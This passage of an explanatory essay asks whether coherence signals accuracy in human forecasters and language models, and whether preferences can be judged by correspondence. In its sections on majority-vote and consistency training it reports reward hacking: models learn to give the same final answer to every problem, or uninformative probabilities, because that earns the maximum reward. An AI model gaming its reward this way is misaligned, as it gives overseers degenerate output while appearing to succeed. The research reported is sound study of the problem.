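A perfectly coherent person gets a weight of 1, and a higher value of β gives incoherent people less weight. With β = 10, the person in the example gets a weight of about 0.18. Suppose a second person is coherent and gives Armstrong a probability of 0.9. The simple average of that and the first person's corrected answer of 0.6 is 0.75, while the weighted average is about 0.85. But if the second person instead gives Armstrong 0.1, weighting makes the group less accurate, because its answer falls from 0.35 to about 0.18.

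Collins and colleagues tested this formula and two others on data from earlier experiments. One of the others, which Fan and colleagues used in 2019, depends only on rank. The most coherent person gets a weight of 1, the next a half and the third a third. Collins and colleagues coherentized all the answers first, so any further improvement came from the weighting.

In one set of experiments, 58 psychology students judged groups of related statements on 60 topics, such as the first person on the moon. Giving more weight to the more coherent students reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with a simple average. In the other set, 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle from statistics about their genes, and weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. These are the best results from hundreds of combinations of formula, severity and group size, so an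 organisation that had to choose its method in advance should expect a smaller reduction. The 21.4% reduction came from a version of the ranking rule so severe that, in effect, only the most coherent person or people on each topic counted.

Weighting worked better when the students saw related statements far apart than when they saw them together. If the statements about Armstrong and Aldrin appear one after the other, a student who doesn't know the answer can still make the numbers add up. When dozens of other statements separate them, the student can't easily stay coherent by remembering earlier answers. A student who knows the right answer will be coherent either way, so coherence is a better sign of knowledge when the statements are far apart.

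Coherence is a poor sign of knowledge when people can achieve it by accident. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. Under the most severe coherence weighting, larger groups were sometimes less accurate than groups of 25, because they were more likely to include one of these people. Confident people with mistaken beliefs cause the same problem. In the experiment with the intelligence analysts, weighting by coherence was slightly worse than a simple average.

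Collins and colleagues also weighted people by their coherence on questions other than the one they were answering. This worked fairly well in the turtle experiments, where every question required similar reasoning. For general knowledge, it helped only slightly when related statements were far apart and hardly at all when they were together. A student's coherence about the moon landing gave some indication of whether they knew who landed there, but little indication of what they knew about other subjects.

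### What explains the link

People who are coherent on one set of questions tend to be accurate on another, most likely because the same abilities help with both. Coherence on the first set can't directly cause accuracy on the second. A poker player whose answers about suits add up to 1,000 hasn't corrected their answers about balls in an urn. Something about the person must improve both, such as skill with numbers or willingness to think hard about each question.

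General intelligence probably isn't enough to explain the link between coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues cite a 2012 study of college students in which intelligence correlated 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence alone connected the two, the correlation between them would be about 0.17 × 0.28, or 0.05. Imperfect tests make all such figures too low, but a more specific skill in reasoning about probability would fit the evidence better. It would explain why the link is clear in card games and turtle genetics but weak in general knowledge, where people mostly need to know the facts.

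Coherence and accuracy are related for two other reasons when researchers measure both on the same question. One is that people who know the answer are coherent as a result, as in the general knowledge experiments. The other is that coherentizing someone's answers reduces their squared error without adding any knowledge or ability. This reduction can be large for people whose probabilities add up to 165%, but it is small for people who are only slightly incoherent.

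Zhu and colleagues suggest that the underlying difference between people is how many cases they recall or imagine before answering. In the earlier Bayesian sampler example, someone who imagined ten cases for each estimate gave three exclusive possibilities a total of 108%. Someone who imagined only one case for each would give an average total of 133%, and their separate estimates would also tend to be further from the truth. The model can also explain the doctors, if expertise made the cases they drew on more realistic but not more numerous. That would make the doctors more accurate but no more coherent.

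The model reproduced the main results of the poker experiment when Zhu and colleagues chose the number of imagined cases for each group to fit those results. They did not measure how many cases anyone imagined, and they claim only that the model is sufficient to explain the pattern. More sampling and shared ability are compatible explanations. People with better memories or more motivation may imagine more cases, which could make them both more coherent and more accurate.

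## Whether consistency makes language models more accurate

The Coherence Forecasting Scale can help an organisation pick good forecasters before any outcomes are known. A similar test would be useful for language models, because people ask them about events years away and researchers hope to use them for work that is too difficult for any person to assess. In both cases, nobody has the correct answers, but anyone can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. This check helps identify accurate models only if consistent models tend to be right.

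### Checking forecasts before the outcome

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wrote ten checks based on the rules of probability. For each check, they asked a model several logically related questions separately and compared the probabilities it gave.

They measured the size of a violation by the profit it would guarantee a trader. In a simple Dutch book, the trader bets at fixed prices, but here the price moves as the trader bets. Moving the price of a claim from q to p earns ln(p/q) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it is false, and a negative result is a loss. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its denial 0.6. The trader gets the largest guaranteed profit by moving these to about 0.45 and 0.55.

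| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the claim from 0.5 to 0.45 | loses 10.6 cents | gains 9.6 cents |
| Moving the denial from 0.6 to 0.55 | gains 11.7 cents | loses 8.6 cents |
| Total | gains about 1 cent | gains about 1 cent |

The arbitrage measure is therefore about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. The measure is larger for the same gap when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they guarantee the trader almost 6 cents.

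The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They used 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that an AI system wrote from news articles. All the questions were settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores. The table shows how strongly violations of each check correlated with worse Brier scores.

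| Check | Requirement | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
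| And-or | A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A if B" and "A if not B", weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
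| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only one of these correlations is above 0.9. Because it is the highest of twenty and comes from a small group of forecasters, it probably overstates how well the conditional check would do with other models. But both checks on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the prediction-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten consistency checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier scores than the knowledge test did.

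### Newer models

These eight models are now far behind the best ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a share's return the next day falling in a certain range. The profit a trader could guarantee ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, depending on the model. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave a very similar order to ranking them by guaranteed profit, with a correlation of 0.91.

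This correlation may also be too high. Andrews and Sarkar calculated both scores from the same answers, and incoherence by itself worsens a Brier score. This effect could matter for the least coherent models, particularly because share prices are so hard to predict that little else would separate the models' Brier scores. The training data of several models may also have included the outcomes, and a model that had memorized them would look both accurate and coherent.

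The study does show that incoherence is more than random variation. Its main model, GPT-OSS-120B, was incoherent even though 95% of its answers were identical across five runs. Irrelevant remarks in the question, such as a mention of a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could increase its incoherence about tenfold.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once removed almost all of the incoherence in its answers. But coherence may be a weaker sign of knowledge when the events are presented together, as it was for the students who saw related statements together.

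### Making one forecaster more consistent

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program took a question, generated related ones, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a probability for each. It then made the trader's adjustments and reported the new probability for the original question. In some versions, it repeated the process up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

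This doesn't contradict the accuracy theorems, which guarantee a better total score for all the related questions. The program reported only one of the answers, and a single answer can get worse, as the one about Neil Armstrong did.

The reported answer improves on average only if the related questions draw out something the first one did not. A model that misjudges a candidate's chance of winning will probably make the same mistake when asked about the chance of losing. Some checks are also easy to pass without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question, as four people did in the turtle experiments, perfectly satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

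### When agreement is a sign of truth

A simpler test is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Agreement among these answers is reliability rather than coherence, but people treat both as evidence of truth.

Suppose three answers to a yes-or-no question are independent, and each has a 0.7 chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. If each answer has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.352, so the majority is less likely to be right than a single answer. Adding more answers strengthens both effects.

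| Chance that each answer is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if answers are independent and each has a chance above 0.5 of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. When a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if that chance is below 0.5. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one in a large sample. Voting fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

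Shared errors weaken the benefit of majority voting. If the three answers with a 0.7 chance of being right are copies of one another half the time and independent otherwise, the majority is right with probability 0.742 instead of 0.784. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives a general formula.

 This 2026 paper considers N answers that each have a probability p of being right, with an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the share of right answers is then:

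p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 answers are worth only about 3.3 independent ones, and adding more hardly helps.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because identifying the best model requires an answer key, but the 87% figure shows that agreement between models can be poor evidence that an answer is correct.

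### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model tries many problems, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Usually an answer is rewarded if it matches the correct one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded agreement instead. Their model answered each maths problem 32 times, and they rewarded each answer that matched the most common one.

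The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak matched the one from training on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the highest possible reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model, which correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave its final answer as 0.

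Even the early gains need explaining, because rewarding the majority answer seems to add no information. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this reward drives a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a model trains on many problems at once. The updates from correct votes tend to share a direction, while those from wrong votes largely cancel out because their directions are unrelated.

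To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correct rewards. Reversing them at random left the average direction of the training update unchanged. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length moved the update far from the correct direction. Shared errors therefore do more damage to training than frequent errors do, as is also true in voting.

Majority-vote training also helped on problems outside the training set. Of 66 difficult problems on which the model's majority answer had been wrong, the majority answer was correct on 13 after training, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. But training on correct answers worked better.

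| | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 74.7% |
| Trained on majority votes | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Trained on correct answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it could already reach by voting.

Wilson and colleagues analysed only about 20 training steps. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports longer experiments, in which accuracy rose and then fell with every reward tested that was based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. When accuracy began to fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. Training on small sets of problems avoided the decline.

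Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided collapse in three ways. They used majority answers from the original model throughout, trained on only the easiest third of the problems, or stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed stable when a model was rewarded for giving the same answer to a question and a rephrased version of it. That reward doesn't rule out collapse in principle, since a model that answers 0 to every question would also earn it.

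### Fitting labels together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a different kind of consistency. Their method labels a set of statements as true or false without an answer key. It looks for labels with a high score on:

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much mutual predictability counts towards the score. A contradiction occurs when, for example, two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true. The method starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting labels.

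| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on other labels | Older method based on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used the method on a larger scale, to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

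Logical consistency contributed little to these results directly. The older method, which searches inside the model for a signal that has opposite values for a statement and its negation, was much less accurate. In Wen and colleagues' method, the penalty for contradictions mainly prevented useless solutions, such as giving every item the same label. When they removed the penalty, accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions task, but on the helpfulness task their method almost always gave every item the same label.

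Mutual predictability is closer to the philosophers' idea of beliefs that support one another than to the probability rules. It depends on what the model learned from its original training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods like this one work by keeping the new labels close to that knowledge. If so, they can only bring out what the model already knows.

Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. That rule was unrelated to what the model treated as a good poem, and the method did no better than guessing. People can also be consistent without knowing the answer. When five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, their answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% were right, compared with about 80% for the model.

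Labels can also be consistent with each other but track the wrong property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models whether political statements were factually correct. With almost every method they tested, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. They used a substitute for Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original. But it shows a serious risk, because nobody would notice the mistake without an answer key.

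### Consistency as a sign and as a target

Training against Dutch books produces similar failures. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) penalised small models for the profit that a trader could guarantee from their probabilities. The profit from inconsistent answers about a claim and its negation fell to about a hundredth of its original level, but half the training runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration on questions with known answers prevented this collapse without reducing accuracy. A larger model was almost perfectly consistent, but it was also almost totally confident on most questions. The training did not stop models from stating falsehoods.

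Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. In the 2025 study *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a model learned from the outcomes of real events. Its violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell by 15% overall, although it became less consistent on negation. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalties for incoherence as a supplement to other training signals.

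Among language models not trained to pass consistency checks, passing them is a moderately good sign of accuracy, probably for much the same reasons as among people. But a model trained to be consistent can become so without becoming more accurate, by giving every problem the same answer or every event a probability of 50%. Adjusting the intelligence analysts' probabilities to make them coherent avoided this problem because it changed them only as much as coherence required, whereas training can change a model's answers in any way that earns the reward.

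## Whether preferences and values can be judged by correspondence

Anyone can check an election forecast against the result, but no later event will show that someone was right to prefer pears to apples. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who takes a shopping list to the shops while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, which should match the world, and desires are like the shopper's.

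A preference can be incorrect only if there is something it ought to match. Philosophers and economists have proposed several candidates, including a person's actual experience, the preferences they would have if they reasoned better, and moral facts. Others think there is nothing a preference ought to match.

### Hume and the coherent tyrant

David Hume is the classic source for the view that preferences and values cannot be judged by correspondence. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it depended on a false belief. For example, someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it isn't.

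Many of Hume's followers add that a person's preferences should be coherent. This goes further than Hume, who thought that knowingly preferring a lesser good to a greater one was not contrary to reason, even when both goods were one's own. On this modern view, coherence is the only thing anyone can demand of a person's ultimate aims.

An evil person can have coherent preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, whose sole aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. His preferences are transitive, nobody can use him as a money pump, and his beliefs about how to cause pain may be perfectly accurate. A Humean can reply that irrationality isn't the only fault a person can have. Caligula is cruel, and everyone else has good reason to stop him. This reply is fair if the question is how well he reasons, but it implies he has made no mistake.

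In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) distinguish "goal rationality", whether a person's goals are reasonable, from "structural rationality", whether the person's choices are coherent given those goals. Their example of a goal that someone might call irrational is wanting to torture more animals, other things being equal. They observe that economists have avoided judging goals and concentrated on whether choices are coherent. The economist Amartya Sen argued that even the coherence of choices can't be judged in isolation.

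### The last apple

Suppose a fruit basket with one apple left reaches a guest at a dinner party. The guest would like the apple but politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. These choices break the rule that adding an option shouldn't reverse a preference between two others, because adding a second apple reverses the guest's preference between taking the first apple and taking nothing.

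The guest has done nothing unreasonable. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". Nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Arkes and colleagues add that the guest may be following a consistent strategy, such as taking the last item only when everyone else has had one, which leads to different choices in different situations.

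New options can also reverse a preference by conveying information. In a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer at an unfamiliar restaurant can have steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then mentions that snails and frog's legs are also available, and the customer switches to steak. The customer likes steak only when it is cooked well and believes that only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs.

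The customer wants a good meal with either menu, and the longer menu changes only a belief about the kitchen, which can be true or false like any other belief. The guest learns nothing from the second apple, but it changes the act of taking one, which no longer deprives anyone of the last apple.

Sen's argument is weaker support for correspondence than it may seem. Sen judges a person's choices by that person's own aims, which are separate from the choices but still belong to the person. A Humean can accept that coherence means coherence with one's aims, whatever they are, and that an observer has to know the aims to judge it. The apple example doesn't imply that the aims themselves should match anything.

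### Redescribing the options

A defender of consistency rules can answer that Sen described the options badly, because taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts. A guest who ranks taking one of two apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last one, has not reversed any preference.

But redescribing options in this way can excuse any choices. A traveller who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to London, and London to Rome has circular preferences. If each option's description includes the alternative, however, the traveller has chosen "Rome rather than Paris", "Paris rather than London" and "London rather than Rome". No option now appears in more than one choice, so the preferences can't form a circle. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that when the whole menu becomes part of each option's description, breaking the usual consistency rules is logically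 impossible. The rules then can't be used to separate good choices from bad ones.

They propose a middle course, in which an option on one menu counts as the same option on another unless choosing it from one differs from choosing it from the other in some respect the person cares about. The guest cares about leaving the last apple for someone else, so the redescription is legitimate. If the traveller cares only about which city they visit, "Rome rather than Paris" is the same option as Rome, and the traveller's preferences are still circular.

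In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) remove from the menu whatever a social norm forbids, leave the other options unchanged, and test whether the person chose the best of them. When only one apple is left, taking it would be impolite, so the guest's only permitted option is to take nothing. They present this as a way for the usual theory of rational choice to coexist with Sen's criticism.

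Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people don't always obey norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though they would leave the last pear. The method also has a problem similar to the one with redescription, because any choices would pass if a norm forbade everything the person didn't choose. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on what the norms can be, so the test is only as reliable as the evidence that the person accepts them.

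Both methods therefore depend on knowing what the person cares about, as Sen claimed. When someone appears to break a consistency rule, either they have chosen incoherently or the observer has left out something that matters to them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think an observer can never be certain which, because there is no limit to the concerns a person might have.

An observer can still test a redescription, however, even if the test doesn't give certainty. If manners explain the guest's choice, the guest should eat the last apple when alone at home. Tversky and Kahneman tested an alternative reading of the Linda problem in a similar way. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, also accepts that there are practical reasons to use consistency conditions, even though nobody can defend or interpret them without an external reference.

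### Experienced well-being

One way to judge preferences by correspondence is to compare them with how people feel when they get what they chose. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of the outcome itself, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word.

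They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His preferences are coherent, but half the time they may lead to pain he could easily have avoided.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one study, patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their pain every minute and later rated the whole procedure. Their overall ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of their pain at the worst moment and in the final moments, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied widely around an average of 23 minutes.

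If people judge a painful experience by its worst moment and its end, adding milder pain at the end should improve their memory of the whole. The table illustrates this with invented pain scores from 0 to 10.

| | Pain in each minute | Total pain | Average of worst and last minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter procedure | 3, 6, 8, 7 | 24 | 7.5 |
| Longer procedure | 3, 6, 8, 7, 3 | 27 | 5.5 |

Researchers tested this on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the procedure as significantly less unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues report that people generally choose to repeat whichever episode they remember as better, even when it involved more discomfort. But everyone agrees that duration matters when researchers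 draw their attention to it, so such choices seem to be errors by people's own standards.

These studies show that someone's preference can conflict with a measurable fact about them. People also mispredict how they will feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored using measured experience to appraise economic policies, partly because people underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

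However, the conflict is a mistake only if the person is trying to have a better experience, and measurements of pain can't settle whether that should be the aim. A patient might reasonably prefer the longer colonoscopy because a less unpleasant memory would make it easier to come back for the next one. A mountaineer may know that a climb will be miserable from start to finish and still want to have done it. Kahneman and colleagues likewise limit their analysis to outcomes for which "a separate value judgment" has made experience a relevant criterion.

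### Purified preferences

Many economists want to correct people's mistakes but let them decide what is good for them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Working out what people would prefer under those conditions is called preference purification.

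Purification is straightforward when everyone agrees on how to rank the options. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different prices. Customers who fail to find the cheapest tariff have presumably made a mistake, because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity.

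Most inconsistent preferences have no such ranking behind them. In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said what they would sell it for. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference seems irrational, but it does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

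Infante and colleagues doubt that better reasoning would reveal the answer. They imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. If this information doesn't settle which is better overall, SuperReasoner can take whichever is more prominent without making any error. In that case, removing Joe's limitations would leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

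In their view, purification assumes that everyone has an inner rational agent with complete and stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychologists have no theory of how such an agent would form its preferences.

A similar problem arises for people who try to purify their own preferences. Leonard Savage found that his choices broke the independence rule, because he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 in one situation and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 in another. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

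| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, because they pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, so he switched to preferring Gamble 3 and felt that he had "corrected an error".

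He could have become just as coherent by switching to Gamble 2. Infante and colleagues point out that his new question produced one more inclination, which he happened to trust more than the others. They see nothing wrong with resolving the conflict this way, but they deny that it revealed a preference he already had.

One could instead look for the coherent preferences closest to a person's actual ones, as coherentization does for probabilities. This does not require an inner agent. But coherentizing probabilities works because there is a truth for them to move closer to. Any single price for the mug is coherent, and the dispute is about whether there is a true price for the student to get closer to.

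A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may still need such a method if the patient's earlier answers about health risks conflict. Infante and colleagues do not object to making the answers consistent so that the doctor can use them, provided nobody claims to have found what the patient really wanted.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also defends purification, but he judges preferences against the person's well-being. He regards preferences as more like judgments than feelings. In his view, self-interested, well-informed and undistorted preferences are good evidence of what would benefit a person, but well-being does not consist of satisfying them. A preference can then be mistaken in much the way a belief can. But this view requires an account of what well-being is, and purification was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that question.

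### Fitness and moral facts

Scientists can measure biological fitness without asking anyone what they value, and it is a natural standard for the choices of animals but a poor one for people. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children reduce their fitness but get what they want. Kahneman and colleagues note that natural selection doesn't favour maximising pleasure. Evolution may explain many of people's preferences, but it doesn't follow that people ought to have the preferences that would leave the most descendants.

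Moral facts would be a more direct answer to Caligula. If suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, then someone who ranks a world with more suffering above a world with less has the order wrong. Facts about what is worth wanting could also apply outside morality. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will feel just as bad on a Tuesday, so his mistake isn't a false belief about the pain. Parfit thought the man's preferences were plainly irrational.

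A Humean can try to explain this case through coherence. When Tuesday arrives, the man cares about his pain as much as anyone, so he will regret his choice and would pay to undo it. His preferences conflict over time, and he can foresee the conflict. But this explanation doesn't cover Caligula, whose preferences never change.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Even if they do, nobody can score a person's values against them the way one scores forecasts, because no event reveals the answers. Moral facts could still exist, since a claim can be true even if nobody can check it. But people still need a way to decide which moral views to accept, and the method many philosophers use relies heavily on coherence.

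### Reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, a person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person gives up whichever seems less credible after reflection, and continues until the principles and judgments all fit together. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nelson Goodman had earlier described a similar way to justify the rules of logic and of learning from experience.

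Suppose someone believes that people should always keep their promises, but also that a driver who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should stop to take an injured stranger to hospital. The judgment about the driver is probably more credible than the principle, so they add an exception to the principle. In other cases, people revise the judgment instead. Someone may think that animal suffering doesn't matter because animals can't reason, then notice that newborn babies can't reason either. If they are sure that babies' suffering matters, they need a better argument about animals or a different view of them.

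Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that this procedure only rearranges what people already think. If the initial judgments have no credibility, making them fit together doesn't give them any. A slaveholder could begin with the conviction that some races exist to serve others, adopt principles that support it, and reach a stable equilibrium that is still prejudiced. Similarly, making random probabilities coherent doesn't add any knowledge to them.

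Rawls's method has some protection against this. It starts only from considered judgments, which exclude those that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This rules out the slaveholder's judgment, but someone who owns no slaves may hold the same view calmly and sincerely, and the method would not exclude that person's judgment.

Norman Daniels and others defend a wider version, in which people must also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories about psychology and society. This version does more to correct prejudices, because they often depend on factual claims. Defenders of slavery, for example, made false claims about the abilities and happiness of enslaved people. A wide equilibrium has to fit the evidence as well as the person's values, so it can be judged partly by correspondence. This requirement has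 less force against someone who accepts all the facts but doesn't care about the people concerned.

Another reply is that there is no alternative, because any argument for a moral view has to start from something the person finds credible, and so does an argument against relying on such starting points. Scientists also adjust theories and data to fit each other, but they can make new observations that contradict everyone's expectations, and it is doubtful whether moral judgments provide anything similar.

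Some philosophers go further and hold that there are no moral facts beyond what people would accept in reflective equilibrium. Brandt's objection then no longer applies, because there is nothing else for the judgments to get wrong. But this view also implies that if the slaveholder's equilibrium really is stable, the slaveholder's view is correct for the slaveholder. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to either posit moral facts that don't depend on anyone's equilibrium or argue that all fully informed people would reach the same one.

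### Means and ends

Most everyday preferences don't raise these difficulties, because people want most things for the sake of something else. An instrumental preference is for something a person wants because they believe it will help them get something else. A final preference is for something they want for its own sake.

Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus because they want to be at work by nine and think the train is more punctual. Records show that the train arrives in time on 75% of days and the bus on 85%. As Hume would have agreed, the commuter's preference rests on a false belief, and they would be better off with the bus by their own standards.

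The commuter may also enjoy reading on the train. If being on time is worth $20 to them, the bus's advantage of 10 percentage points is worth $2 a day, so they should still take the train if they value the reading at more than $2. They can check the percentages against the records, but not the dollar values.

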